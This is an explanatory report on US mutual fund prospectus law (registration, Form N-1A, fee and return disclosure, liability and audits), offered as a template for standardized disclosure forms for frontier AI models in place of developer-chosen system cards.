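# Fund Prospectus Rules as a Template for Frontier AI Disclosure

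## Funds, prospectuses and AI system cards

A mutual fund is a company that pools investors' money in a portfolio of stocks, bonds or other securities, and continuously sells and redeems its own shares. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Investment Company Act of 1940 require a fund to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and to give buyers a prospectus, a legal document that sets out its aims, costs, risks and past returns. Companies that build the most capable AI models also publish documents about their products' risks, called system cards, but each company largely decides what goes into them and in what order. Fund law, which regulators have been revising for decades, is an example of how to turn such documents into a standard disclosure.

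### What fund investors buy and cannot see

A fund share is a proportionate claim on the fund's portfolio and the income from it. Investors buy shares from the fund and sell them back to it, directly or through a broker, as the SEC explains in *Mutual Funds and Exchange-Traded Funds (ETFs)* (2016), a guide for the public. Each business day the fund subtracts its liabilities from its assets and works out the value of one share, called the net asset value. A morning order goes through at the value the fund calculates later that day, usually after the exchanges close, so the buyer commits money before knowing the price.

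At the end of 2025, 8,030 mutual funds held $31.4 trillion, according to *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026) by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association. Households held 87% of that money, and 72.7 million households owned funds, according to ICI's *US Mutual Funds* (2026). Most buyers are ordinary savers, many of them putting money aside for retirement.

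Fund investors give up most of their control over their money to a professional adviser, who picks the securities without their direct say. They can watch the share price, but they cannot tell from the price alone whether a good year came from skill, luck or a risk that has not yet gone wrong. They also cannot easily check how the fund calculated the price, or whose interests the adviser had in mind when buying.

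The U.S. Congress listed these dangers in the *Investment Company Act of 1940*. The first was that people might buy and sell fund shares without "adequate, accurate, and explicit information, fairly presented". Managers might also run a fund for their own benefit or for that of brokers and affiliated companies. They might use unsound methods to value its assets, borrow too much, or change the character of the business without the shareholders' consent.

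### What the two Acts require

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars anyone from offering a security to the public before filing a registration statement, the full disclosure filing, with the SEC. No one may sell the security until that statement is in effect, and the buyer must receive a prospectus before or with the security. The Act has exemptions, including one for private offerings to a limited number of people. An ordinary company faces registration when it wants to raise money, but a mutual fund issues new shares every business day, so the duty applies to it continuously.

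The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulates the fund itself as well as the sale of its shares. A fund must tell the SEC what it intends to do with investors' money, including whether it may borrow, make loans or concentrate on a single industry, and which of its policies it can change only by a shareholder vote. Congress also required annual filings with the SEC and reports to shareholders at least twice a year, including a list of the securities the fund owns and their value. The 1940 Act also restricts how the people who run a fund may behave, unlike the 1933 Act, which governs selling. Funds register under both Acts on a single SEC form, Form N-1A.

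In fund law, "registered" means that a fund has filed with the SEC, not that the SEC has approved it. A fund is registered under the 1940 Act as soon as the SEC receives its notification. Under the 1933 Act, the SEC may examine a registration statement to check whether the disclosure meets the rules. According to the SEC's summary of the securities laws, the disclosure is meant to let "investors, not the government" judge whether to buy. The SEC requires the information to be accurate but does not guarantee that it is. It has no power under the 1940 Act to supervise a fund's investment decisions or judge their merits.

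Under Section 23 of the 1933 Act, an effective registration statement is neither a finding that its contents are true nor an approval of the security, and it is unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise. The 1940 Act has a similar rule for funds, although a fund may truthfully state that it has registered. The SEC can suspend or revoke a fund's registration if the filing is missing, incomplete or misleading, after giving the fund at least thirty days to fix the problem. It cannot revoke registration because the fund is a poor investment. A fund with high fees and poor performance can stay on sale for years if it reports both accurately and obeys the conduct rules.

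### Fees and flows

Investors pay for a fund in two main ways. A sales load is a one-off charge for buying or selling shares, and it usually goes to the broker who made the sale. The expense ratio is the fund's yearly running costs as a percentage of its assets. People in the industry measure small differences between percentages in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

The SEC staff publication *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees and Expenses* gives the example of an investor who writes a $10,000 check to a fund with a 5% load. The broker gets $500 and the remaining $9,500 buys shares. If the fund's expense ratio is 0.40%, running costs take about $38 from the holding in the first year. At 0.99%, they take about $94. These ratios are the asset-weighted averages for equity funds in 2025 and 2000, respectively, according to ICI's *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026). If the securities in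 the portfolio neither rose nor fell for twenty years, the running costs would total roughly $730 at the lower ratio and $1,710 at the higher one, both more than the $500 load.

The load is easy to notice because it comes out of the investor's check. Running costs are much harder to see because the fund pays them from its own assets, which slightly lowers the value of every share, and no investor receives a bill. This is a large part of the case for making funds print the expense ratio. But the ratio leaves out what the fund spends on trading its securities and any commission the investor pays separately to a broker, so two funds with the same ratio can cost their investors different amounts.

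Fund flows are the money investors put into a fund minus the money they take out. If investors buy $3 million of a fund's shares in a month and redeem $5 million, the flow for that month is minus $2 million, whatever happened to the share price. Flows and total assets can move in opposite directions. According to ICI, mutual funds had a net outflow of $552 billion in 2025, but rising markets lifted their total assets from about $29 trillion to $31.4 trillion. Flows are useful evidence about disclosure because they show what investors did with their money, which may differ from what they say in surveys.

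### Frontier models and system cards

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as summarizing contracts and writing software, for customers the developer has never met.

Developers train such a model by running a very large body of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, step by step, to improve the output. Nobody writes the resulting behavior down as a set of rules, so even the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do and where it fails. The results depend partly on the tools, prompts, time and computing power the model is given in the test. The same model can look capable under one setup and mediocre under another.

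A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It is the closest thing in AI to a prospectus, since the seller writes it about one product around the time that product goes on sale. But the SEC prescribes the items a fund must answer, while an AI developer mostly chooses which tests to run and how to report them, although some state laws now require it to publish certain information.

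In *The LLM Public Offering*, Jia notes that frontier developers have no single gatekeeper comparable to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines or the SEC for financial firms. The FDA decides whether a drug may go on the market, but the SEC makes no such decision about a fund. A model disclosure form (a standard document for frontier models) that followed the fund pattern would be a filing, not a license. An agency could check that the developer had answered every item, but it would not certify the model as safe, and the developer could not advertise the filing as a safety certification. Giving a government body the power to keep dangerous models off the market would require a separate law.

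### Why look to fund law

Most proposals to bring AI under securities disclosure call for filings about companies rather than fund prospectuses. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, conclude that AI "needs a prospectus", by which they mean company filings. They want large private developers to meet the reporting standards of listed companies, and they want firms to report serious AI incidents to investors as they happen. Firms would decide what to report by whether it matters to someone investing in them. Jia, writing before any frontier developer had filed to sell shares to the public, expected such a filing to reveal the developer's accumulated losses, its contracts with chip and cloud suppliers, and its legal liabilities over training data.

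All of this would help a person deciding whether to buy shares in the developer, but a hospital choosing between two models needs to know how often each one makes mistakes, on what kind of task, and what the developer has done about it. Fund law comes closer to meeting that need because a fund, unusually, is both the company that files and the product that people buy. A fund prospectus therefore describes a product, and thousands of sellers fill in the same form.

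Four features of the fund market have some counterpart in AI, and the number of competing products is the weakest match. ICI counted 772 fund sponsors in the American market at the end of 2025, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Still, each of those companies may offer several models at different prices, and a buyer comparing them finds results from different tests under different setups. A fixed disclosure form could help buyers compare models even when there are few sellers.

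Continuous sale is a better match. Developers sell access to a model by subscription or usage, and they gain new customers every day, as funds do. A document that was accurate on launch day is of limited use to someone who signs up eight months later, because the product may have changed. A developer can alter a model or its safeguards without renaming the service, just as a fund's adviser can replace much of the portfolio without renaming the fund. Fund law requires funds to keep their information current, but publishing a report at launch doesn't by itself create a duty to update it.

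Buyers of funds and AI models also struggle to inspect them. A customer who tries a model on a few dozen tasks learns more about it than a fund investor learns from a share price, but doesn't learn what data the developer used or what safety tests the model failed before release. The trial is also unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand uses, though a customer who runs the model a million times a month should expect about ten such failures in that time.

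Funds are also worth studying because their disclosure did not work well at first. Seventy-six years after the Securities Act, the SEC (2009) conceded that investors had difficulty choosing among more than 8,000 funds, and that prospectuses were often long, legalistic and hard to compare. It required every prospectus to begin with the key facts, in plain English and in a standard order, aiming to fit them into three or four pages. It also let funds send buyers only those pages, as a summary prospectus, and put the full document online. Someone designing a disclosure form for AI models can start from this corrected format.

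The correction may not have been enough, and the case for copying it depends on whether anyone would read a model disclosure form and act on it. ICI's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* reports that 95% of fund-owning households review fees and expenses, but ICI is the industry's own association, and a household can review a fee without opening a prospectus. The readers who matter might be intermediaries, such as rating firms, employers and evaluators, who read on behalf of others. Acting on the form could mean choosing a different model, refusing to use one for a risky task, or pressing its developer to fix a fault.

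## Registering a fund and filling in its prospectus

### From filing to first sale

A company that wants to launch a mutual fund fills in Form N-1A and submits it through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, where the public can read it. The fund pays no fee when it files, but later pays the SEC based on how many shares it sells, net of redemptions. Preparing a response takes an average of 278.3 hours, according to the cover of the 2021 version of the SEC's *Form N-1A*. Sponsors that already run funds often add the new one to an existing company as a "series", with its own portfolio and objectives. They then amend a registration statement already in effect instead of filing a new one.

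SEC staff read the draft and send comments to the fund. A reviewer might question a line in the fee table, or ask why a fund with "income" in its name plans to hold shares that pay no dividends. The fund replies in writing, files an amended draft and may get more comments. The SEC later publishes the comments and replies. The staff can press a fund to explain a risky strategy more clearly, but not to abandon it.

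Under the 1933 Act, a registration statement takes effect twenty days after filing, and an amendment restarts the count. That is rarely long enough for comments and replies, so a new company usually requests a delay when it files. Once the SEC staff have no more comments, the company asks the SEC to make the statement effective on a chosen date. Under Rule 485, an amendment adding a new series to an existing company takes effect 75 days after filing unless the fund postpones it or the SEC steps in, so the reviewers have a deadline. The fund can start selling shares once the statement is effective.

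### Getting the prospectus to buyers

Since 2009, the SEC's Rule 498 has let a fund meet its duty to deliver a prospectus by sending the summary prospectus, provided it meets the rule's conditions. The SEC last amended the rule in December 2025, and the current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Summary Prospectuses for open-end management investment companies*. A summary may describe only one fund. It consists of a short cover section followed by the answers to Items 2 to 8 of Form N-1A, in that order, with nothing added. The fund may not bind it together with sales brochures.

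The fund must also post the full statutory prospectus, the latest shareholder reports and other background documents on a website, free of charge, and keep them there for at least 90 days after the sale. The web address on the summary must lead straight to the documents, not to the company's home page. Readers must be able to move easily between the summary and the longer documents. If anyone asks for a paper copy, the fund must mail it within three business days.

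If a fund fails to post the documents online, handing over the summary no longer counts as delivering the prospectus under Rule 498, and the sale may violate the 1933 Act. A temporary website failure does not have this effect if the fund had reasonable procedures and fixes the problem promptly. A fund that mails a paper copy late breaks the rule, but handing over the summary still counts as delivering the prospectus.

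The SEC's *Enhanced Disclosure and New Prospectus Delivery Option* (2009), which created the summary prospectus, cited a 2006 ICI survey of recent fund buyers. Sixty percent found prospectuses somewhat or very difficult to understand, and nearly nine in ten preferred a summary, either alone or with a longer document. At an SEC roundtable the same year, investor advocates and fund companies agreed that buyers most needed to know a fund's objectives and strategies, risks, costs and past performance.

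Funds took up the option quickly. The SEC's *Tailored Shareholder Reports for Mutual Funds and Exchange Traded Funds* (2022) estimated that about 92% of funds used summary prospectuses. Wide use is weak evidence that the summary helps investors, since a fund also saves money by mailing a few pages instead of a thick booklet. A later section describes experiments that directly tested the summary's effect on investors' choices.

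### Keeping it current

The 1933 Act limits how old the information in a prospectus can be. Once a prospectus has been in use for more than nine months, its information may be no more than sixteen months old. A fund whose financial year ends in December therefore has to replace its figures by the end of the following April. In practice every fund rewrites its prospectus once a year.

Funds file most yearly updates under paragraph (b) of Rule 485, which lets an amendment take effect immediately or on a date the fund picks, without waiting for SEC staff to read it. The fund may use this route for new financial figures and minor changes. A material change, such as a new investment strategy, is filed under paragraph (a) and normally takes effect after 60 days, to give the staff time to comment. The fund and its lawyers are the first to judge whether a change is material.

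A fund must disclose some changes before its annual update. If the portfolio manager resigns in July, the fund files a supplement, known as a "sticker", and sends it with the prospectus from then on. According to DFIN (2026), a company that prepares such filings, changes in strategy, fees or operations can also require an amendment. A fund that keeps selling shares with an outdated prospectus risks liability for misleading buyers.

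With each update, the fund also files a machine-readable version of its answers to Items 2, 3 and 4, which cover its objectives, fees, strategies, risks and returns. Software can then collect every fund's expense ratio without anyone copying it by hand. A supplement that changes one of these answers needs a new data file too. This file may be more useful than the printed prospectus to intermediaries such as rating firms, which compare thousands of funds.

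### The three parts of the form

Part A of Form N-1A is the statutory prospectus. The SEC designed it for "an average or typical investor" who may know little about law or finance, and it tells funds to avoid long legal and technical discussions. Part B is the Statement of Additional Information (SAI), which covers matters such as the directors, the brokers the fund uses and its financial statements. The SEC considers these details useful to some investors but unnecessary in the prospectus, so a fund supplies the SAI free to anyone who asks. Part C contains exhibits and other information for the registration file, including the fund's charter and its contract with the adviser.

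Items 2 to 8 must come at the front of the prospectus in numerical order, preceded only by the cover and a table of contents. A fund may not add anything to these items, which keeps marketing out of the pages investors are most likely to read. Elsewhere it may add charts or explanations, as long as they do not mislead readers or obscure the required information. When a prospectus covers several funds, each fund's objectives, fees, strategies and returns must appear together, before those of the next fund.

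| Item | What the fund must state |
|---|---|
| 2 | Its investment objective |
| 3 | Its fees, a worked example of their cost, and how much it trades |
| 4 | Its main strategies, main risks and past returns |
| 5 | Its adviser, and the names, titles and length of service of its portfolio managers |
| 6 | The minimum investment, and how to sell shares back |
| 7 | How the tax authorities may treat the money it pays out |
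| 8 | That payments to brokers may influence what they recommend |

The SEC controls some of these answers much more tightly than others. It supplies the wording for Item 8, which a fund may replace only with something comparable. Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and are treated by many people like bank accounts, must print a warning that begins "You could lose money by investing in the Fund." The SEC prescribes both the calculation and the layout for fees and returns.

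The rules are loosest on risk. A fund must summarize its principal risks in plain English and, in most cases, state that investors can lose money. It does not have to estimate how likely a loss is or how large it might be, so two funds with almost identical portfolios can describe their risks quite differently. In 2020 the SEC proposed changing how prospectuses present fees and risks, but it left those changes out when it adopted the rest of the package in 2022. System cards are largely about risk, which is the area where fund law offers them the least standardization.

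### Fees

The fee table in Item 3 has one part for charges investors pay directly and another for costs the fund pays out of its assets. The first part lists sales loads and other one-off charges, and it must show the maximum load even if many investors qualify for a discount. The second part lists yearly costs as percentages of the investment: the adviser's management fee, the fund's spending on distribution, and other expenses. It also gives their total, the expense ratio, to the nearest basis point.

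Detailed instructions remove several ways of making the total look smaller. For example, an adviser may temporarily give up part of its fee to attract buyers, but the main total must show what the fund would cost without the discount. The fund may add a discounted figure only if the discount will last at least a year from the date the registration statement takes effect. It must then disclose when the discount is expected to end and who can cancel it. If fees have changed materially, the fund must recalculate last year's expenses as if the current fees had applied throughout.

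A fund that invests in other funds must also add their costs to its own. Otherwise a sponsor could advertise almost no expenses for a fund that just held other, expensive funds.

Because the expense ratio excludes trading costs, the fund must also report its portfolio turnover, which compares how much it traded during the year with the average value of its portfolio. A turnover rate of 100% means, roughly, that the fund replaced its whole portfolio within a year. A higher rate can indicate higher trading costs, but investors can't calculate from it how many dollars they paid.

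Few people can easily work out from a percentage what they would pay over ten years, so the table ends with an example in dollars. Every fund must assume that an investor puts in $10,000, earns 5% a year before expenses, reinvests all dividends and sells everything at the end of one, three, five or ten years. Each fund uses the same 5% rate, whatever its past or expected returns, so that only the funds' charges can make the results differ.

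An investor who puts $10,000 into a fund with a 5% load and a 1% expense ratio first pays a $500 load. If the fund returns 5% before expenses, the remaining $9,500 grows by 4% in the first year, to $9,880. The average balance over the year is $9,690, and 1% of that is about $97. Adding the load gives a first-year cost of $597. For an index fund with no load and a 0.05% expense ratio, the same calculation gives $5.

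| Time held | 5% load, 1% expense ratio | No load, 0.05% expense ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | $597 | $5 |
| 3 years | $802 | $16 |
| 5 years | $1,025 | $28 |
| 10 years | $1,663 | $64 |

The load makes up most of the expensive fund's cost at first, but running costs overtake it during the fifth year. After ten years they come to $1,163, more than twice the load.

Even so, the example understates how much the higher fees cost the investor. The difference in fees over ten years is about $1,600, but the investor in the expensive fund ends up with $14,062 and the index fund investor with $16,212, a gap of about $2,150. The extra $550 or so is the growth that the first investor's fees would have earned if they had stayed in the account. Form N-1A requires a fund to print the fees paid but not this lost growth.

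### Returns

In Item 4, the SEC fixes the period, the calculation and the type of benchmark that funds must use when they report performance. This removes most of a fund's freedom to choose flattering years, leave out its sales load or compare itself with a weak index.

A fund must print a bar chart of its total return in each of the last ten calendar years, or each year since it began if it is younger, with the number beside each bar. If a new adviser has taken over, the fund may, under certain conditions, start the record from the date of the change.

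The fund must also give its best and worst quarterly returns, because a yearly return can hide a sharp fall during the year. For example, a fund that loses 20% between January and March and gains 25% over the rest of the year ends where it started. Its bar for that year shows a return of zero, and readers can see the loss only in the worst-quarter figure.

Below the chart is a table of average annual returns over one, five and ten years. Item 26 of the form gives the formula:

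P(1 + T)^n = ERV

P is a hypothetical first payment of $1,000, n is the number of years, and ERV is the "ending redeemable value", the amount an investor would receive by selling everything at the end. The fund solves for T, the steady yearly rate that would turn the first amount into the second:

T = (ERV / P)^(1/n) − 1

The formula is stricter than an ordinary average. If a fund gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next, the two returns average zero, but a $1,000 investment grows to $1,500 and then falls to $750. The formula gives a loss of 13.40% a year, which is the steady rate that would turn $1,000 into $750 over two years.

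The fund must subtract the maximum load from the first $1,000 and assume that all distributions buy new shares. It must also include the recurring fees that every account pays and any charge for selling at the end. These instructions make a large difference to returns over short periods. Suppose the fund with the 5% load earned 4% every year after expenses. Only $950 of the first $1,000 is invested, and it grows to $988 in a year, so the one-year return in the table is −1.20%. The average annual return is 2.94% over five years and 3.47% over ten, because the investor pays the load only once.

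The bar chart for the same fund would show a gain of 4% every year because it excludes loads. A fund with a load has to disclose the exclusion next to the chart, but someone who looks only at the bars will get too favorable an impression.

For most funds, the table also shows after-tax returns, calculated at the highest individual federal income tax rates. Few investors pay exactly those rates, and the figures don't apply to people who hold the fund in a retirement account. As with the 5% assumption, the SEC accepted this poor fit so that every fund would calculate its figures the same way.

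Finally, the fund must show the return of a broad market index over the same periods, so that readers can see, for example, that a 9% gain fell short of the market's 14%. The index return has no fees taken out, so even a well-run index fund will usually trail it slightly. A fund may add a second, narrower index, but if it changes its main benchmark it must explain why and show both the old and the new. In 2022 the SEC tightened the definition so that the main index must represent an overall stock or bond market, which means a technology fund, for instance, can no longer compare itself only with technology shares.

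A new fund has no returns to report, so the form allows it to leave out the bar chart until it has completed a full calendar year. The fund also estimates some of its expenses, labels them as estimates, and calculates the $10,000 example for one and three years only.

### Reporting the holdings

The summary prospectus describes a fund's strategy but doesn't list the fund's holdings. The SEC's 2007 proposal would have required it to list the ten largest, updated every quarter. The final rule in 2009 dropped both requirements. Holdings had not been among the key facts that the roundtable participants agreed on, and a list of them goes out of date much faster than a fee table or an investment objective. Ten names also reveal little about a bond or index fund with hundreds of securities. Investors could already find the full list in other filings.

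One of those filings is Form N-CSR, which a fund submits to the SEC twice a year with its financial statements and a complete list of its investments. The other main source is Form N-PORT, which the SEC introduced later. It reports a fund's complete holdings for each month and data on risks the SEC monitors, such as how sensitive the portfolio is to interest rates, how easily the fund could sell its assets and how much it has borrowed.

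The SEC and the industry have argued for several years about how quickly N-PORT data should reach the agency and the public. Funds have been filing their monthly reports in batches, within 60 days after the end of each quarter, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's notice *Commission Approves Amendments to Investment Company Reporting Requirements* (2024). The SEC may therefore not see a fund's January portfolio until the end of May. The public sees only the portfolio for the last month of each quarter.

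In August 2024 the SEC voted 3–2 to speed up the reporting of fund portfolios. Funds would file each month's report within 30 days of the end of the month, and the SEC would publish it 60 days after the end of the month. The public would see each fund's portfolio twelve times a year instead of four.

In April 2025, after a presidential memorandum and feedback from the market, the SEC postponed those changes by two years. The new dates are November 2027 for larger fund groups and May 2028 for smaller ones, according to The 40 Act Blog, a law firm's site on fund regulation.

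In February 2026 the SEC proposed to undo part of the reform. Its *Proposed Amendments to Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026) would give funds 45 days to file each monthly report and return to publishing one portfolio per quarter. The SEC is concerned that outsiders can use frequent disclosures in ways that raise a fund's costs. For example, traders who can tell that a fund is gradually building a large position can buy the same shares first and push up the price. The SEC would still receive all twelve monthly portfolios, so it would know considerably more than investors do.

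### Short reports for existing shareholders

The summary prospectus is mainly for people choosing a fund. People who already own shares in a fund also receive a report every six months, and by 2022 these reports had grown far too long for most readers. SEC staff found that the average annual report was about 134 pages long and that some exceeded 1,000. Sponsors often combined many funds, each with several share classes with different fees, in one document, so investors had to search for the few pages about their own holding.

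The SEC's 2022 rule replaced these volumes with short reports, which funds had to start using by July 2024. Each report covers a single share class of a single fund. The new Item 27A of Form N-1A limits what the report may contain, much as Rule 498 limits the summary prospectus. It includes an expense table, basic facts about the fund, a chart or table of its holdings by category and, in the annual version, a discussion of its performance. The financial statements and the full list of holdings have moved to the fund's website and Form N-CSR. Funds must also tag the short reports so software can read them, as the National Law Review noted.

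The expense table gives the cost of a $10,000 investment over the past six or twelve months, based on the fund's actual return. The example in the prospectus instead assumes a 5% return so that buyers can compare funds.

Before adopting the rule, the SEC published a sample report and asked investors what they thought of it. One commenter hired a market research firm to put the SEC's questions to more than 2,000 fund investors. Of those who responded, 91% said the short reports would be useful for monitoring their investments, and 78% thought the length was about right. These answers show that people liked the sample, but they didn't have to find a fee in it or decide whether to keep a fund, so the survey can't show whether the new format improves their decisions.

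The same rule requires funds to send shareholders the report itself, on paper or, for those who have chosen electronic delivery, usually through a link in an email. Previously a fund could mail a paper notice with a web address for the report. In July 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation E-Delivery, which would let funds and other firms deliver documents electronically without first getting the recipient's consent. Shareholders generally pay for printing and postage through the fund's expenses, so they would share in the savings, but some who now get reports by mail may never open the email.

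## Making the statements reliable: liability, audits and conduct rules

A fund writes its own prospectus, and the SEC does not guarantee that it is true. Investors who lose money after a false statement can sue, outside auditors check the accounts, and the 1940 Act limits what managers may do with the portfolio. The right to sue is weaker than it appears, because the way funds price their shares makes damages hard to prove.

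### Who is liable for a false statement

Section 11 of the 1933 Act applies if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a fact needed to keep it from misleading people. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important in deciding whether to buy. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, buyers can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement. Even when they must show reliance, they don't have to prove that they read it, so section 11 can protect people who never open a prospectus.

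Buyers can sue the fund, everyone who signed the registration statement, the directors, the underwriter that distributes the shares, and the auditor for the figures it certified. The fund cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful, but the others can. To do so, a director must have investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statements, by the standard of a prudent person managing their own property. For the parts an auditor certified, the director only needs to have had no reasonable ground for doubt. Directors can therefore rely on the auditor for the accounts, but must investigate the description of strategy and risks themselves.

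Section 12(a)(2) covers anyone who sells a security by means of a misleading prospectus or conversation. The seller has a defense if it did not know the truth and could not have found it out with reasonable care. A buyer who still owns the shares can return them for the purchase price plus interest, less any income received. Under both section 11 and section 12(a)(2), buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have discovered it. In any case, they must sue within three years of the public offering under section 11, or of the sale under section 12(a)(2).

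The 1940 Act has its own ban on false statements in section 34(b), which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Destruction and falsification of reports and records*. The ban covers everything a fund files or sends out under the Act, and some of the records it must keep. An auditor who certifies part of a document is treated as having made the statements in that part.

Enforcing section 34(b) is mainly the SEC's job. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that section 47(b) of the same Act does not let private parties sue to cancel contracts that violate it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the 1940 Act expressly allows only two kinds of private suit: claims that an adviser breached its fiduciary duty over fees, and claims to recover insiders' short-term trading profits. Under the U.S. Code, a plaintiff who wins a fee suit can recover no more than the adviser received, and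 nothing for any period more than a year before the suit began.

Fear of lawsuits also affects how funds write. *Prospectus Disclosure and Delivery Requirements* (Glazer and Dee, 2017), a guide by two fund lawyers, describes the prospectus as both a source of information and a form of legal protection. It notes that few investors read the prospectus carefully before buying, but their lawyers do after a loss. Besides answering every item on Form N-1A, a fund must add any other material fact needed to keep its answers from being misleading.

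One fund told investors that it sought a relatively stable value by holding mortgage securities with a short average life. It warned that rising interest rates could slow repayments on the mortgages, but did not explain that slower repayments would turn its holdings into longer-term securities, whose prices swing more. When rates rose and the shares fell, investors sued, and in 1997 a federal court refused to dismiss the case.

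Lawyers who worry about such cases want to add more detail, while the SEC wants short documents. The usual compromise is to put the detail in the SAI and make it legally part of the prospectus by reference. The law also protects a fund that follows an SEC rule in good faith, so a fund that uses the summary prospectus properly should be safe from a claim that the summary left out something in the full document.

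### Why investors struggle to prove damages

Section 11 measures damages by how far a security has fallen below the price the buyer paid. The defendant can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused some or all of the fall. In 1995 Congress added a similar limit to section 12(a)(2).

This works reasonably well for an ordinary company. If its shares trade at $10 because the prospectus exaggerated its sales, and drop to $7 when the truth comes out, the $3 fall is a fair estimate of what the false statement cost. But a fund calculates its share price from the value of its assets, so the price doesn't depend on what investors believe about the fund.

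Suppose a prospectus says that a fund keeps no more than 10% of its money in mortgage bonds, but the fund has 50% in them. An investor pays $10 for a share, and the securities behind that share are worth exactly $10. Mortgage bonds then lose 40% of their value while the fund's other holdings stay flat, and the share falls to $8. The fund admits its error the next day, but the share stays at $8 because the portfolio hasn't changed. If the fund had kept to its 10% limit, the share would be worth $9.60. The excess mortgage bonds cost the investor $1.60, even though neither the false statement nor its correction changed the share price.

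*A Shaky Future for Securities Act Claims Against Mutual Funds* (Geffen, 2009) argues that this should defeat nearly all claims against funds under sections 11 and 12(a)(2). On this view, the adviser's conduct causes the loss, and investors must use other laws to recover it. Geffen is a lawyer for the fund industry, but several courts have reached the same conclusion. In 2011 a federal court in New York dismissed a suit against a State Street bond fund that had allegedly hidden its exposure to mortgages.

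Courts in California and Massachusetts had already rejected this defense in three cases, as Geffen recounts in *Federal District Court Rebuffs Mutual Fund's Prospectus Liability*. They held that a prospectus can cause a loss by concealing a risk that later materializes. The court in a case against Charles Schwab also warned that the industry's reading would "effectively insulate mutual fund companies" from many claims. The New York court replied that these judges had started from the policy they preferred, and said it was bound by the wording of the statute.

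In 2019 another federal court in New York declined to follow the State Street decision and accepted the concealed-risk argument, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The investors still lost because they had not identified a material misstatement, the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019) reported.

The concealed-risk approach would let the investor in the example claim the $1.60, which seems a better measure of the harm than zero. But it doesn't cover every false statement. Geffen imagines a bond fund that exaggerates its past returns and later falls in value. The exaggeration may have persuaded people to buy, but it concealed no risk that could have caused the fall. Investors may therefore find it especially hard to recover damages for false past returns, even though these are among the most tightly regulated figures in a prospectus.

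Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, but they must then prove an intent to deceive. In 2011 the Supreme Court limited these suits by ruling that an adviser is not the "maker" of statements in its fund's prospectus. The SEC can bring a case without proving that investors lost money. Also in 2011, it took action over offering documents that presented a Schwab fund as an alternative to cash, with only slightly more risk than a money market fund.

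ICI Mutual, which insures fund companies, warns that class actions over prospectuses can be expensive and damage reputations whatever their merits. This risk gives funds a reason to be careful, but the incentive is poorly targeted, because a fund with an accurate prospectus may also be sued after a bad year. If a fund pays damages out of its own assets, its current shareholders bear the cost, and some of them may have been misled by the same false statement.

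### Auditors, directors and examiners

An independent accountant audits a fund's annual financial statements. This matters more for a fund than for most companies, because investors buy and sell at a price that the fund calculates from its own books. If the fund overvalues its securities, new buyers pay too much and those who sell receive more than their share. The audit does not certify that the fund has described its strategy and risks well.

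At the hearings on the 1940 Act, SEC Commissioner Robert Healy raised the problem that managers usually chose and paid the accountants who judged their financial conduct (U.S. Senate, *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies*, 1940). He wanted shareholders to choose the auditor instead, though he thought the benefit would be "principally psychological", as a reminder of whom the auditor worked for. Under the current U.S. Code, directors independent of the fund's managers vote on the auditor, and shareholders then ratify or reject the choice if the fund holds an annual meeting.

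The 1940 Act also required at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent of its adviser and staff. The adviser must have a written contract that states its pay and lets the fund end it on 60 days' notice. Shareholders must approve the contract at the start, and after two years either they or the board must renew it every year. ICI (2026) welcomed the Supreme Court's June ruling and described these independent directors as the complement to SEC enforcement in the system Congress designed.

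Funds and their advisers must keep the records behind the financial statements, and SEC examiners may inspect those records at any time. Examiners can compare a fund's stated policy with its trades before anyone has lost money. In the mortgage example, they could find the excess bonds while the share was still worth $10.

### Why Congress went beyond the prospectus

The 1933 Act already required a prospectus and let investors sue over false ones, but in 1940 Congress decided that investment companies needed more regulation. In 1935 it had asked the SEC to study "investment trusts", then a common name for such companies, within a year and a half. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Company Regulation*, the study took more than four years. The SEC collected answers from about 700 companies and held public hearings on 250, including almost every company with at least $10 million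 in assets.

Healy (1940), in *Statement of Commissioner Robert E. Healy*, told senators that the public had put more than $7 billion into investment companies, whose assets were by then worth about $4 billion. Some 1,300 companies had opened in fifteen years, and only about half survived. The stock market crash of 1929 explains part of these losses, so the totals do not measure how much managers stole or wasted.

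The evidence of abuse came from the histories of individual companies. Managers had sold their companies worthless securities, borrowed the companies' money and used the companies to rescue their own bad investments. Some attracted investors by their good reputation and then handed control of the company to others without the investors' knowledge or consent. Two men who testified about draining several trusts left the hearings to finish arranging to loot other trusts, and were later indicted.

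Many investors had misunderstood what they were buying. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, paid $260,000 for shares in one company, thinking they were much like life insurance. He eventually got back $20,000. He had not known that regulators supervised insurers and banks but not investment companies.

The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Investment Company Act of 1940 and Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (1940) recommended rules aimed at specific abuses.

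| Problem | Rule in the 1940 Act |
|---|---|
| Insiders sold bad securities to the company or borrowed from it | Insiders may not knowingly trade with the company for their own account or borrow from it, with limited exceptions |
| Managers diverted cash and securities | A bank or a supervised stock exchange firm must hold the securities |
| Complicated debts and share classes weakened ordinary shareholders' claims | A mutual fund may borrow only from banks, and its assets must be at least three times its debt |
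| Old prices let new buyers profit at other shareholders' expense | The securities dealers' association, and after one year the SEC, may regulate pricing |
| Managers changed the investment policy without asking | Shareholders must approve changes to fundamental policies |

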